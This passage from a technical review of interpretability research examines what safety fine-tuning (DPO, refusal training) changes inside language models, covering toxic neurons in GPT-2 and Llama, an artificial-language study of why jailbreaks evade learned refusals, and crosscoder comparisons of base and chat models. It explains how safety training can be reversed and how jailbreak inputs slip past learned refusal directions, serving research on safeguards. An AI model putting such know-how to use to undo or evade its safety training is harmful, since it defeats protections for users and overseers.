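The system with the probe costs about an eighth as much as the cheapest text-only system. The evidence that it is safer is weaker, because it failed once in about 198,000 attempts, and at the two-guard system's failure rate one would expect between one and two failures in that many attempts. The system with the probe also refused slightly more real traffic than two of the text-only systems.

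## Toxicity training in GPT-2: are the toxic features removed?

Probes and steering both depend on features inside the guarded model, but safety fine-tuning may already have removed them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They found directions that make a language model write toxic words, trained the model with DPO to avoid such words, and then re-examined those directions. Their main model was GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019 with 355 million weights. "Toxic" here mostly means swearing, insults and crude sexual language.

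### How a neuron writes a fixed vector

Every layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), made up of neurons. In the model that Lee and colleagues studied, each of the 24 layers has 4,096 of them. A neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the model's activation. Both are weights, so they are the same for every input. Given an incoming activation *x*, the layer computes

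$$m_i = g(k_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where *g* leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into values close to zero. The number $m_i$ is the neuron's own activation, a single number rather than a vector. It determines how much of $v_i$ the neuron adds, but the neuron always writes along the same line.

Adding $v_i$ makes some words more likely. If $e_w$ is the model's vector for the word *w*, the neuron adds $m_i (e_w \cdot v_i)$ to that word's score. Ignoring later layers, this multiplies the word's probability by $\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$ relative to a word the neuron doesn't affect.

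Suppose a neuron has *k* = (1, 1) and *v* = (1, 0.5), the vector for some swear word is (1, 0), and *g* leaves positive numbers unchanged. Before training, a prompt reaches the neuron as *x* = (1.5, 0.5), so the neuron's activation is 2.0. The neuron then adds 2*v* = (2, 1), which raises the swear word's score by 2 and makes the word about 7.4 times as likely.

Training then makes small changes in earlier layers, so the same prompt now reaches the neuron as (0.5, −0.3). The neuron's activation is now 0.2, so it adds only (0.2, 0.1), and the word becomes about 1.2 times as likely. The model swears less, although *k* and *v* have not changed. Any input that still reached the neuron as (1.5, 0.5) would have the same effect as before training.

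### The toxic neurons before and after training

To find such neurons in GPT-2, Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe's input was the last layer's activations, averaged over each comment, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many had a recognisable meaning. For example, one promoted swear words, and another promoted insults such as "arrogant" and "hypocritical".

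They checked that these directions affect what the model writes, using 1,199 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. An automated detector scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. GPT-2's continuations averaged 0.453. Subtracting a multiple of the probe's direction from the last layer lowered this to 0.245, and subtracting a single neuron's value vector lowered it to 0.305.

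The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one was its output when a second method steered it towards toxicity. Training reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The steering used the same probe that picked out the toxic neurons, so DPO may have affected those neurons more than it would have with pairs written by people.

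Training barely changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training (1 would mean the same direction). But the toxic neurons were less active on the same prompts after training. The activations reaching them had shifted in a consistent direction, out of the region where the neurons respond.

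Tiny changes can produce such a shift because so many neurons contribute. Most neurons in GPT-2 are idle on any given text, and an idle neuron's activation is usually slightly below zero. Suppose an idle neuron has an activation of −0.1 and training moves its value vector by −0.01 along some direction. Its output along that direction changes by −0.1 × −0.01 = +0.001, so a thousand such neurons change the total output by +1. As expected, most value vectors in the layers just before the toxic neurons had moved in the direction opposite to the overall shift.

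The training was also easy to undo. Lee and colleagues brought the toxicity score back to 0.458, almost the original level, with a small adjustment inside the trained model and no further training.

They repeated the study on Llama-2-7B, which is about 20 times larger. DPO lowered its toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138 and again left the weights nearly unchanged. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and both were lower for the toxic neurons after training. This time the reversal was incomplete. Toxicity rose to 0.244 at most, which undid a little under half of the reduction from training.

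### How much the toxic neurons explain

The reversal shows that the toxic neurons can still make the model write toxic text, but not that DPO worked by dampening them. Strengthening these neurons would probably make the model more toxic whatever DPO had changed. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dampening explains DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Andrew Lee, the first author of the original study, also co-wrote this correction.

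They used activation patching. They took the model from before DPO, set a chosen group of neurons to the average activations those neurons have after DPO, and left the others to respond as usual. If *T* is the toxicity score, the share of DPO's effect that the group reproduces is

$$\text{share} = \frac{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{patched}}}{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{DPO}}}$$

If DPO worked only by dampening the toxic neurons, patching them should reproduce nearly 100% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. On GPT-2, patching the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity probe lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210, so patching reproduced 24% of the reduction. These scores come from a different detector, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The share was even smaller on the other three models.

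To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron wrote along the probe's direction before and after DPO. A neuron pushes the model towards toxicity when its value vector points towards toxicity and its activation is positive, or when the vector points away from toxicity and the activation is negative. The researchers divided all the neurons whose output had become less toxic into four groups, by the direction of the value vector and the sign of the activation before DPO. They then patched the groups one at a time, keeping the earlier ones patched. The shares below are calculated from the toxicity scores they report.

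| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 most toxic neurons | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Group 1: towards toxicity, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Adding group 2: away from toxicity, negative activation | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Adding group 3: towards toxicity, negative activation | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| Adding group 4: away from toxicity, positive activation | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

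The increase from one row to the next may depend on which groups came before, so it doesn't measure a group's own share of the total effect. On Mistral, all of group 1 had less effect than the 256 most toxic neurons, so the effects evidently don't add up.

Two of the totals exceed 100%, probably because the patching leaves out the neurons that DPO shifted toward toxicity. Between 42% and 48% of the neurons in each model wrote more along the toxic direction after training. When Yang and colleagues patched only those neurons, GPT-2's toxicity rose from 0.545 to 0.853. DPO's benefit is therefore what remains after two large opposing effects partly cancel.

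The four groups don't narrow the mechanism down much, because together they contain more than half of the MLP neurons in each model. Yang and colleagues also observe that neurons pointing towards toxicity became less active and neurons pointing away from it became more active. This pattern follows from how they selected the neurons. They chose neurons that wrote less toxicity after training, and since the value vectors hardly changed, the activations had to move that way.

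The groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When the researchers tried three directions on GPT-2, about 75% of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another.

Across all neurons, the change in a neuron's activation had almost no correlation with how closely its value vector matched the probe (at most 0.004 in any of the four models). This is better evidence that the effect is spread out, since DPO apparently didn't single out the toxic neurons.

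Yang and colleagues also tested whether small, widespread changes are enough to reduce toxicity. In the models from before DPO, they adjusted the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction should lower toxicity. Toxicity fell at least as much as it had with DPO in all four models, though the continuations of ordinary sentences matched the real ones somewhat less well. Such changes are therefore enough to reduce toxicity, but DPO may not have made the same ones.

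The share due to the toxic neurons is uncertain, and no single estimate deserves much weight. Two earlier versions of the work added up changes along the probe's direction instead of measuring the model's output. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* put the share at 31.8%, and *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* put it at 4.9%. All the estimates are below a third, so the correction still holds.

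### Removed, blocked or dampened

*Dampened* is the best fit of the three senses of "suppressed", because the same prompts activate the toxic neurons less after training. The neurons are not blocked, since strengthening them makes the model toxic again. Llama's gates also dampen rather than block, since a lower gate value means a lower activation, and raising it restored part of the effect. *Dampened* still fits after Yang and colleagues' correction, which means that dampening these neurons was a small part of what DPO did.

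There is good but indirect evidence that DPO didn't remove the toxic features. The weights that promote toxic words are still there and still work. The direct test would be to train a new probe on the model after DPO, which Lee and colleagues didn't do.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used probes on Gemma-3-1B's activations, recorded while the model replied to toxic comments, to predict whether each reply was toxic. After ordinary DPO, a newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.958 on a version fine-tuned without DPO. Toxicity was harder to predict from the activations after DPO, but the probe still did far better than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5.

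Probes trained before DPO scored 0.866 on the new model, better than fresh probes, even though a fresh probe could in principle have learned the same direction. One possible reason is that DPO had cut the share of toxic replies from 23% to 11%, which left fewer toxic examples to learn from. Wehner and Fritz warn that their results are noisy and come from a single training run. They also found that they could avoid the drop in probe performance by using a probe instead of a text classifier to choose the preferred and rejected replies for DPO. A fresh probe trained afterwards reached 0.926.

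Someone who found toxic directions before fine-tuning could therefore expect them to still be useful afterwards but to give weaker signals, so a probe might need a lower threshold.

Removing toxicity seems hard even for methods designed to do it. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) used adversarial training to make the activations of toxic and harmless continuations indistinguishable. They then retrained the model lightly on toxic text to see how much toxicity came back.

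| Model and training | Toxicity before training | After training | After light retraining | Share of the reduction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 46% |
| GPT-2 medium, erasure | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 29% |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 25% |
| Gemma-2B, erasure | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 15% |

Erasure held up better than DPO on both models, but some toxicity still returned. The researchers also compared activations on a sample text before and after training. DPO made small changes across many layers and words, while erasure made larger changes, mainly in late layers and at the toxic words. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a method similar to one developed for erasing hazardous knowledge worked poorly on toxicity, which is spread across layers.

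### Larger models and other harms

The main finding, that DPO changes the weights very little and leaves the toxic value vectors in place, has held up on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. However, the toxic neurons explained 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B.

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-2-7B after DPO on general preference data, which covers helpfulness as well as harm. It found that training had shifted the last layer's activations in nearly the same direction for every prompt, and that undoing this shift brought the model close to its earlier behaviour. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' results, because thousands of small changes can add up to one common shift. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave without changing what it believes. That goes well beyond their evidence, which is mostly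 plots from one model family, with few exact figures.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found a more concentrated effect. It ranked neurons in versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma by how much their activations had changed, then patched the top 20,000. This reproduced more than 90% of DPO's safety effect with only 2.9% to 5.7% of the neurons. But 20,000 is nearly 80 times the 256 neurons that Yang and colleagues patched, and the 20,000 weren't chosen for their closeness to toxic words. Both results can be true if DPO relies mainly on neurons that don't promote offensive words.

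None of these models is close in size or training to a current commercial system. Before DPO, GPT-2 medium and the models in Yang and colleagues' study had been trained only to predict text, so DPO taught them to continue a sentence politely rather than to refuse a request. Commercial models go through several kinds of fine-tuning, and their weights may change more than the weights of these models did. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were small and scattered because DPO penalizes drifting from the original model. Comparisons of features in larger chat models provide more direct evidence about commercial systems.

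Toxicity is also an unusually easy harm to trace, because single words often reveal it and a researcher can look up which words a value vector promotes. A request for help with a weapon, by contrast, may contain no offensive words. The toxic neurons also mainly affect the model's output, whereas a safety classifier has to detect harm in its input. Refusal training could work differently. In experiments with an artificial language, it produced a weight change that acts mainly on unsafe inputs.

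## Safety training on an artificial language

A researcher studying what refusal training leaves unsuppressed has to know which inputs are unsafe and which of those the training examples covered. Both are hard to establish for real text. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by inventing a language whose rules determine the correct label of every input. They trained small models to refuse unsafe inputs in this language, then examined how the weights changed.

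### The invented language

Each input contains two operations and a string of 15 to 25 symbols, which are the objects. An operation replaces every symbol with another according to a fixed table, and the model has to apply both operations in turn. For example, if the first operation moves each letter forward one place in the alphabet and the second moves it two, the string "cab" becomes "dbc" and then "fde".

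The objects come from a grammar, a set of rules that expands a starting symbol step by step into a string. The researchers marked some branches of the grammar as mostly safe and others as mostly unsafe. They wanted the label to depend on the combination of operation and object, as it does in real requests, where asking how to design a bomb is unsafe but asking how to design a bicycle or about the history of bombs is not. Of the ten operations used in safety training, two were unsafe with either kind of object, two were safe with either, and six were safe with one kind and unsafe with the other. A model that looked only at the operations or only at the objects would therefore make mistakes.

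The model should respond to a safe input with the transformed string, and to an unsafe input with a row of "null" symbols, which represents a refusal.

The models had about 3 million weights and six layers. After learning the grammar and the operations, each went through one of three kinds of safety training, at a medium or a small learning rate (the size of the training steps). Supervised training uses only the correct responses. DPO also uses the wrong ones, and so does unlearning, which minimises

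$$\text{CE}\big(f(x),\, y^+\big) - \gamma\, \text{CE}\big(f(x),\, y^-\big).$$

Here $y^+$ is the correct response, $y^-$ is the wrong one, and CE is again the cross-entropy. Unlearning therefore makes the correct response more likely and the wrong one less likely, without the frozen copy of the model that DPO needs.

On ordinary tests, every model trained with any of the three methods scored at least 98.6% on safe inputs and refused at least 99.6% of unsafe ones.

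### A weight change that acts on unsafe inputs

To see what safety training had changed, Jain and colleagues subtracted the old weights from the new ones, mainly in the MLPs of the last two layers. If *W* is a weight matrix before training and ΔW is the change, an activation *a* that used to produce *Wa* now produces *Wa* + ΔW*a*. So training affects an input more when ΔW*a* is larger.

Two dimensions are enough to show how such a change can pick out unsafe inputs. Let *W* be the identity matrix, which leaves every activation as it is, and let *v* = (0, 1) and ΔW = −*vv*ᵀ. Then

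$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = a - (v \cdot a)\,v,$$

so the change has the same effect as ablating *v*. The input (1, 2) becomes (1, 0) and loses its whole second number. The input (1, 0.1) also becomes (1, 0), but it has moved by only 0.1 and is almost unchanged. If the second number is large only for unsafe inputs, training has changed how the model processes those and has left the rest nearly alone.

A real ΔW responds to many directions. The researchers separated them with a singular value decomposition,

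$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where $v_i$ is a direction that the change responds to, $u_i$ is the direction it writes in, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. For each input they scaled the activation to length 1 and computed $\sigma_i\, v_i \cdot a$. Unsafe inputs had much larger values than safe inputs, whose values were close to zero. The contrast was sharper with DPO than with supervised training, and sharper at the higher learning rate.

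The two-dimensional example is less accurate about what ΔW writes. In that example ΔW subtracts from the activation, but the measured ΔW wrote mostly in output directions that *W* doesn't use (the left null space of *W*). In a closer example, *W* copies the two numbers and puts a zero in third place, and ΔW copies the second number into the third place. Together they turn (1, 2) into (1, 2, 2) and (1, 0.1) into (1, 0.1, 0.1). The layer has erased nothing, but later layers can use the third number as a signal to refuse.

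The shape of the layer explains part of this result. The first matrix in each MLP turns 192 numbers into 768, so *W* can't reach at least three quarters of the output dimensions, and even a random change would write mostly there. But the change from ordinary instruction training wrote there less. The researchers also found the pattern in the MLP's other matrix, which has fewer outputs than inputs because it turns 768 numbers back into 192.

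The change pulled safe and unsafe inputs apart. Jain and colleagues averaged the activations of each group and compared every input's distance from the two averages:

$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x) - \mu_{\text{unsafe}} \rVert - \lVert a(x) - \mu_{\text{safe}} \rVert$$

A positive τ means the input is closer to the safe average. After safety training, the inputs formed two clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers, and DPO and unlearning separated them further than supervised training did. In the model trained with DPO, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones. Some clustering is expected, because the model has to give the same response to every unsafe input.

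The researchers got better evidence by changing the weights to *W* + αΔW and observing the models' output, where α = 0 gives the model before safety training and α = 1 the model after it. In the two-dimensional example, α = 1.5 turns (1, 2) into (1, −1) and (1, 0.1) into (1, −0.05), so enlarging the change still has little effect on the safe input. Similarly, with α above 1, the supervised models withstood more attacks and lost little accuracy on safe inputs. Models trained with DPO or unlearning showed no such gain.

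Training may have stopped too early for the supervised models. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) proposes the same operation for real language models. It assumes that preference training moves the weights in a straight line towards a better model but stops partway. If training covered 80% of the distance, enlarging the change by a quarter would cover the rest. A method that had already covered the full distance would gain nothing from this.

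### Inputs that defeated the training

Jain and colleagues then tested the models on attacks that imitate jailbreaks. The table shows how accurately the models carried out instructions they should have refused, so lower accuracy is better.

| Safety training | Learning rate | Ordinary unsafe inputs | Least effective jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | medium | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.5% |
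| Unlearning | small | 31.2% | 51.2% | 95.2% |
| DPO | medium | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% |
| DPO | small | 40.7% | 56.1% | 93.6% |
| Supervised | medium | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% |
| Supervised | small | 72.8% | 92.5% | 100% |

The figures for ordinary unsafe inputs seem inconsistent with refusal scores above 99%, so the outputs were presumably scored differently for each. The unsafe-input figures still serve as a baseline for the jailbreaks. Stronger training helped a great deal against the least effective jailbreak but hardly at all against the most effective one.

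The successful attacks had activations close to those of safe inputs, and closer than the activations of ordinary unsafe inputs were. These activations had little component along the directions that ΔW responds to, so the learned change barely acted on them and the model processed the attacks as it would have before safety training. As the researchers strengthened one kind of attack in ten steps, its activations moved gradually towards those of safe inputs.

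The researchers found the same pattern in the model's sensitivity, which is how much a small change in the input alters the model's strongest output score. Safety training had lowered sensitivity for unsafe inputs and raised it for safe ones. Sensitivity for successful attacks fell in between, and the stronger attacks were closer to the safe inputs.

This analysis covers only attacks that worked, so some resemblance to safe inputs is almost guaranteed, since the model answered both. The resemblance already appears in the input to ΔW, which is more informative because it locates the failure. ΔW mostly did not act on these inputs, rather than acting on them and having its effect cancelled by later layers.

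Training therefore suppresses what lies along the directions its examples covered. Suppose the activation in the two-dimensional example had a third number for a kind of harm that was missing from the safety examples. An input with activation (1, 0.1, 2) would be clearly harmful, but ΔW would change it no more than it changes a safe input. Multiplying ΔW by 1.5 would hardly help, because ΔW has almost no effect on this activation to begin with.

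The models also carried out the unsafe instructions almost perfectly under the most effective attacks, so safety training had not removed that ability. On ordinary unsafe inputs, "blocked" seems the closest of the three senses, since ΔW mostly adds a signal and leaves the rest of the activation in place. In GPT-2, by contrast, DPO dampened the toxic neurons. But dampening remains possible here too, because Jain and colleagues didn't check whether a model still computes the answer when it refuses.

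### Coverage in a real model

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, tested the effect of coverage more directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, further to refuse jailbreaks, and varied the number of examples of each kind of jailbreak in the training data. Three kinds succeeded 61% to 82% of the time when the data contained no examples of them, and 0% to 5% of the time when it contained 160 of each. One kind never succeeded after only ten examples, while another still succeeded 45% of the time after twenty.

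Pan and colleagues also compared the model's activations before and after training. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Several smaller ones responded to recurring patterns in the training attacks and were largely unrelated to whether the request was harmful. After one of these smaller directions was ablated, the model could no longer refuse one kind of jailbreak but still refused other kinds. Its refusals evidently depended partly on shortcuts, like those of the attack detectors that learned which dataset a prompt came from. Pan and colleagues then used their analysis to design a new attack, which still succeeded 30% of the time after the model had trained on 160 examples of it.

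A narrow change does have the advantage of preserving the model's other abilities. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) projects each safety update during training so that it doesn't affect the activations that general tasks use. The method improved safety without lowering accuracy in mathematics or coding. But such a change will also fail to alter the model's response to any harmful input whose activations resemble those of ordinary inputs.

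### How much carries over to larger models

Jain and colleagues repeated some of their measurements on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using short prompts that pair an action with an object. The chat versions separated safe from unsafe prompts into clusters. They examined Llama-2 more closely and found that its base model didn't form these clusters, and that the weight change again lay largely in the left null space of the original weights. Activations also shifted more for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, and this difference grew in deeper layers.

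However, Meta never released the version of Llama-2 between instruction training and safety training. The measured ΔW therefore includes changes from both, and part of it is unrelated to refusal. These checks also support only the account of how safety training works, while the finding about inputs that defeat it comes from the artificial language.

Comparisons between a base model and its chat version can also mislead because researchers usually put only the chat model's prompts in a chat format, as Nakamura (2026) points out in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this mismatch made the activation change look 2.0 to 3.9 times as complex as it did when both versions received the same format. With matching formats, 12 to 17 directions out of at least 3,584 captured 95% of the change. Ordinary contrasts such as English against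 French needed only about two to three times as many directions, so this concentration isn't specific to safety.

Refusal depends on these few directions, but much more in one model than in the other. When Nakamura ablated the three largest in a band of middle layers, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 99% to 0% on Gemma-2-9B but only from 97% to 80% on Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating random directions had little effect on either model.

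There is also good evidence that the MLPs are the right place to look. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, then counted refusals on harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused. In one pair of models, copying all the MLP weights restored 17 to 27 of 30 refusals, depending on the dataset, while copying the attention weights restored 2 to 10. MLPs contain most of a model's weights, which may explain part of the difference.

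The same experiments only partly match the artificial model. The most useful MLP weights were in layers 8 to 11 of models with 28 or 32 layers, whereas Jain and colleagues concentrated on the last layers. Copying more of the safety-trained weights sometimes reduced refusals, so the effects of changes in different layers aren't additive.

Real models may also have neurons involved in refusal before safety training begins. *SafeEvo* (2026) describes a method that trains only those neurons. The artificial model had to learn its null response during safety training, which may be why the change to its weights wrote so much in directions that the old weights didn't use.

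The strongest challenge comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They found that, in five Llama and Qwen models, later training on harmful data used the main directions of the safety-related weight change no more than training on mathematics did. Confining an update to these directions preserved more of its effect than confining it to random ones, whether the effect was better mathematics or more harmful answers. Removing these directions from an update from training on both kinds of data reduced both effects. The artificial language's simplicity may therefore partly explain why safety training on it produced a change that acts almost exclusively on unsafe inputs.

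Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts activate largely overlapping sets of directions. This is compatible with the clusters that Jain and colleagues saw, because two groups can vary along the same main directions and still have different averages. A probe can tell them apart by that difference alone.

The result about successful attacks also needs qualifying for larger models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) plotted 150 successful jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B-chat alongside harmful and harmless requests. The jailbreaks resembled harmless requests at layer 5 but had moved towards the harmful ones by layer 15. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found that successful jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which also processes images, occupied a separate region from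 both harmless inputs and harmful ones that the model refused.

These inputs were evidently distinguishable from safe ones, even though they didn't trigger a refusal. They would be like (1, 0.1, 2) in the extended example, which looks safe along *v* but stands out in the third number. A separate probe might therefore catch some of the inputs that the model fails to refuse. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that a small classifier could reliably separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts using activations from early layers. But its jailbreaks came from public collections in which many share a recognisable style, so the classifier may have learned to detect that style.

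## Comparing features before and after chat training

Weight changes such as ΔW show where training altered a network, but not which concepts it affected. To find that out, researchers compare features in a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with features in the chat model built from it. Features from separate SAEs can be hard to match across the two models, because each SAE's dictionary may divide up concepts differently. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single dictionary for both models.

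### One dictionary for two models

Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested them on Google's Gemma 2 2B, using activations from the middle layer. A crosscoder takes the two models' activations for the same text *x* and computes one strength $f_j(x)$ for each feature. It then rebuilds each activation with its own set of directions:

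$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Because the strength is the same for both models, the sizes of the two directions show how much the feature contributes to each. A single number compares them:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

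Minder and colleagues call a feature base-only if this number is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. Here are four invented features:

| Feature | Size in base model | Size in chat model | Δ | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website menus | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | base-only |
| French text | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | shared |
| Insults | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | none of the three |
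| Requests for a summary | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.975 | chat-only |

Using one strength for both models simplifies the comparison but hides some kinds of suppression. If chat training dampened the insult feature on only some texts, the crosscoder couldn't record a lower strength for the chat model on those texts.

### Shared features that look new

A direction of size zero in the base model doesn't prove that the base model lacks the feature. The original crosscoder minimises its reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to

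$$\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right),$$

and this penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only in two ways.

Minder and colleagues call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature has strength 1, a true size of 1 in the chat model and a true size of 0.1 in the base model. If training minimises the squared error plus 0.4 times the size, the best size is 0.8 for the chat model and exactly 0 for the base model, because any larger size in the base model would add more to the penalty than it removes from the squared error.

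The other error is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. If the direction has size 2 in both models, a shared feature of strength 1 has a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. The two separate features have penalties of 2 each, for the same total, so training does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features with almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, however, the two features were mostly active on different texts. The two models may represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different situations.

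To prevent both errors, the researchers replaced the penalty with a limit of 100 active features per input, on average. The limit doesn't push small directions toward zero, and two separate features use more of it than one shared feature.

They also developed a check called latent scaling. It finds the multiple of a feature's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations,

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2,$$

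and does the same for the chat model. If the ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0, the feature is specific to the chat model. If it is near 1, the feature is about equally present in both. The table counts a chat-only feature as false if the ratio exceeds 0.6.

| Model | Chat-only features, original method | False | Chat-only features, corrected method | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
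| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |

On Gemma, the correction also cut the number of base-only features from 1,437 to 5, in a dictionary of 73,728. This is some evidence that chat training removes very few features, but 5 is probably too low. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, point out that crosscoders favour shared features, because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually produced more false ones.

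### Refusal features in the chat model

Minder and colleagues identified five of Gemma's chat-only features as related to refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, one to stereotypes about groups of people, one to harmful content in the user's message, and one to sensitive topics in general. The fifth activates after the model has refused.

To interpret each feature, the researchers read texts that activated it to different degrees, guessed what it responded to, and tested the guess on prompts they wrote themselves. The stereotype feature activated at 47.9 on a remark about disliking French people and at 0 on a question about building a bomb. The feature for sensitive topics activated on both.

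They also strengthened two of the features while the chat model answered a question about making cheese. With the harmful-instructions feature strengthened, the model said it couldn't give instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotype feature strengthened, it warned that stereotypes are harmful. Both times it still went on to discuss cheese-making. This shows that the features can produce different kinds of refusal, but they tested only one prompt, and the result doesn't show that ordinary refusals depend on these features.

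Broader evidence that the chat-only features matter for the model's behaviour comes from an experiment on the 3,176 features with the highest Δ. The researchers added one half of these features at a time to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Adding the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens measured, compared with 6% for the other half.

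*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which describes a crosscoder variant for narrower kinds of fine-tuning, also reports a refusal feature that is most active on words such as "cannot" and "unable". But a crosscoder can't show whether training created such a feature or made an existing one activate on different inputs. Barez and colleagues still list attributing features to fine-tuning as a challenge.

### Features whose role changes

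In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied the SAEs unchanged to the chat versions. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. SAEs trained on a base model therefore describe its chat version fairly well.

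To test whether the dictionary transfers simply because the two models' activations are nearly the same, the researchers looked at the roughly 13% to 17% of tokens on which the activations differed substantially. The SAEs still captured much of what had changed. On such a token, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

A study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B measured how much more active each SAE feature was on harmful than on harmless instructions, in both the base model and the chat model. Only 5 of the 64 features with the largest differences in the base model were also in the top 64 for the chat model.

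From each list they built an approximation of the chat model's refusal direction and ablated it. Before ablation, a classifier judged all of the chat model's answers to harmful instructions safe. Ablating the approximation built from the chat model's features lowered the safe share to about 10%, while ablating the one built from the base model's features lowered it only to about 70%. The features that matter for refusal were thus already in the base model's dictionary, but most of them were not among those that responded most to harmful instructions before chat training.

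Two things may exaggerate the difference. The target was the chat model's refusal direction, which favored the chat model's features. The researchers also read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat format, but read the base model's at a line break after the instruction. In Nakamura's experiments, a similar format mismatch made the effect of training look more complex, so some of the apparent drift here may come from the mismatch.

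The other 59 features on the base model's list are particularly relevant to finding misses. They responded to harmful instructions before chat training but no longer rank among the top 64. Training may have weakened their response, or other features may have overtaken them. The overlap between the lists doesn't show which happened.

### Small shifts in activations, large shifts in features

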